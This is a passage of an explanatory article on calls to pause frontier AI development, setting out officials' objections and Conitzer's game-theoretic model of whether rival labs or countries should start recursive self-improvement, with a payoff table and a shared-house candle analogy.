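In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". That suspicion is understandable, because a slowdown would benefit whichever companies are ahead when it begins. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks competing incentives make a slowdown unlikely even though the companies' leaders are now asking for restraint.

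Conitzer uses a game to examine the argument that a rival will go ahead anyway. Two companies or countries each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Each side that starts gains 1, and its project does expected damage *r* to both sides.

| *r* | If both start | If neither starts | Each side's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | each gains 1/2 | 0 | start |
| 3/4 | each loses 1/2 | 0 | start |
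| 3/2 | each loses 2 | 0 | hold back |

Only the middle row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would be better off if neither did. At the lowest risk, racing is good for both sides. At the highest, neither side should race whatever the other does, because the expected harm to itself exceeds its gain. If a disaster would be 100 times as bad as the gain is good, the three rows correspond to probabilities of 0.25%, 0.75% and 1.5%. Bessent's argument therefore depends on an estimate of the risk as well, though he didn't give one.

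The argument for racing is stronger if another developer joining doesn't add to the risk, for example because such systems either always destroy humanity or never do. Conitzer compares this to two neighbors who like candles and share a house that may be so flammable that a single lit candle would burn it down. If one neighbor is already lighting candles, the other might as well do the same. But if neither has started, and the danger outweighs the pleasure, neither has a reason to begin. The neighbors need a way to make an agreement and check that both are keeping to it, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want governments to develop this for AI.

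Rivalry is thus a good argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against preparing to slow down together. Even if every country took part, a long halt could delay medicines and require worldwide monitoring of computing. It could also make AI less safe, because researchers may learn how to control advanced systems mainly by building and studying them, and that work would be delayed. If chips kept improving during the halt, AI progress might also jump when it ended.
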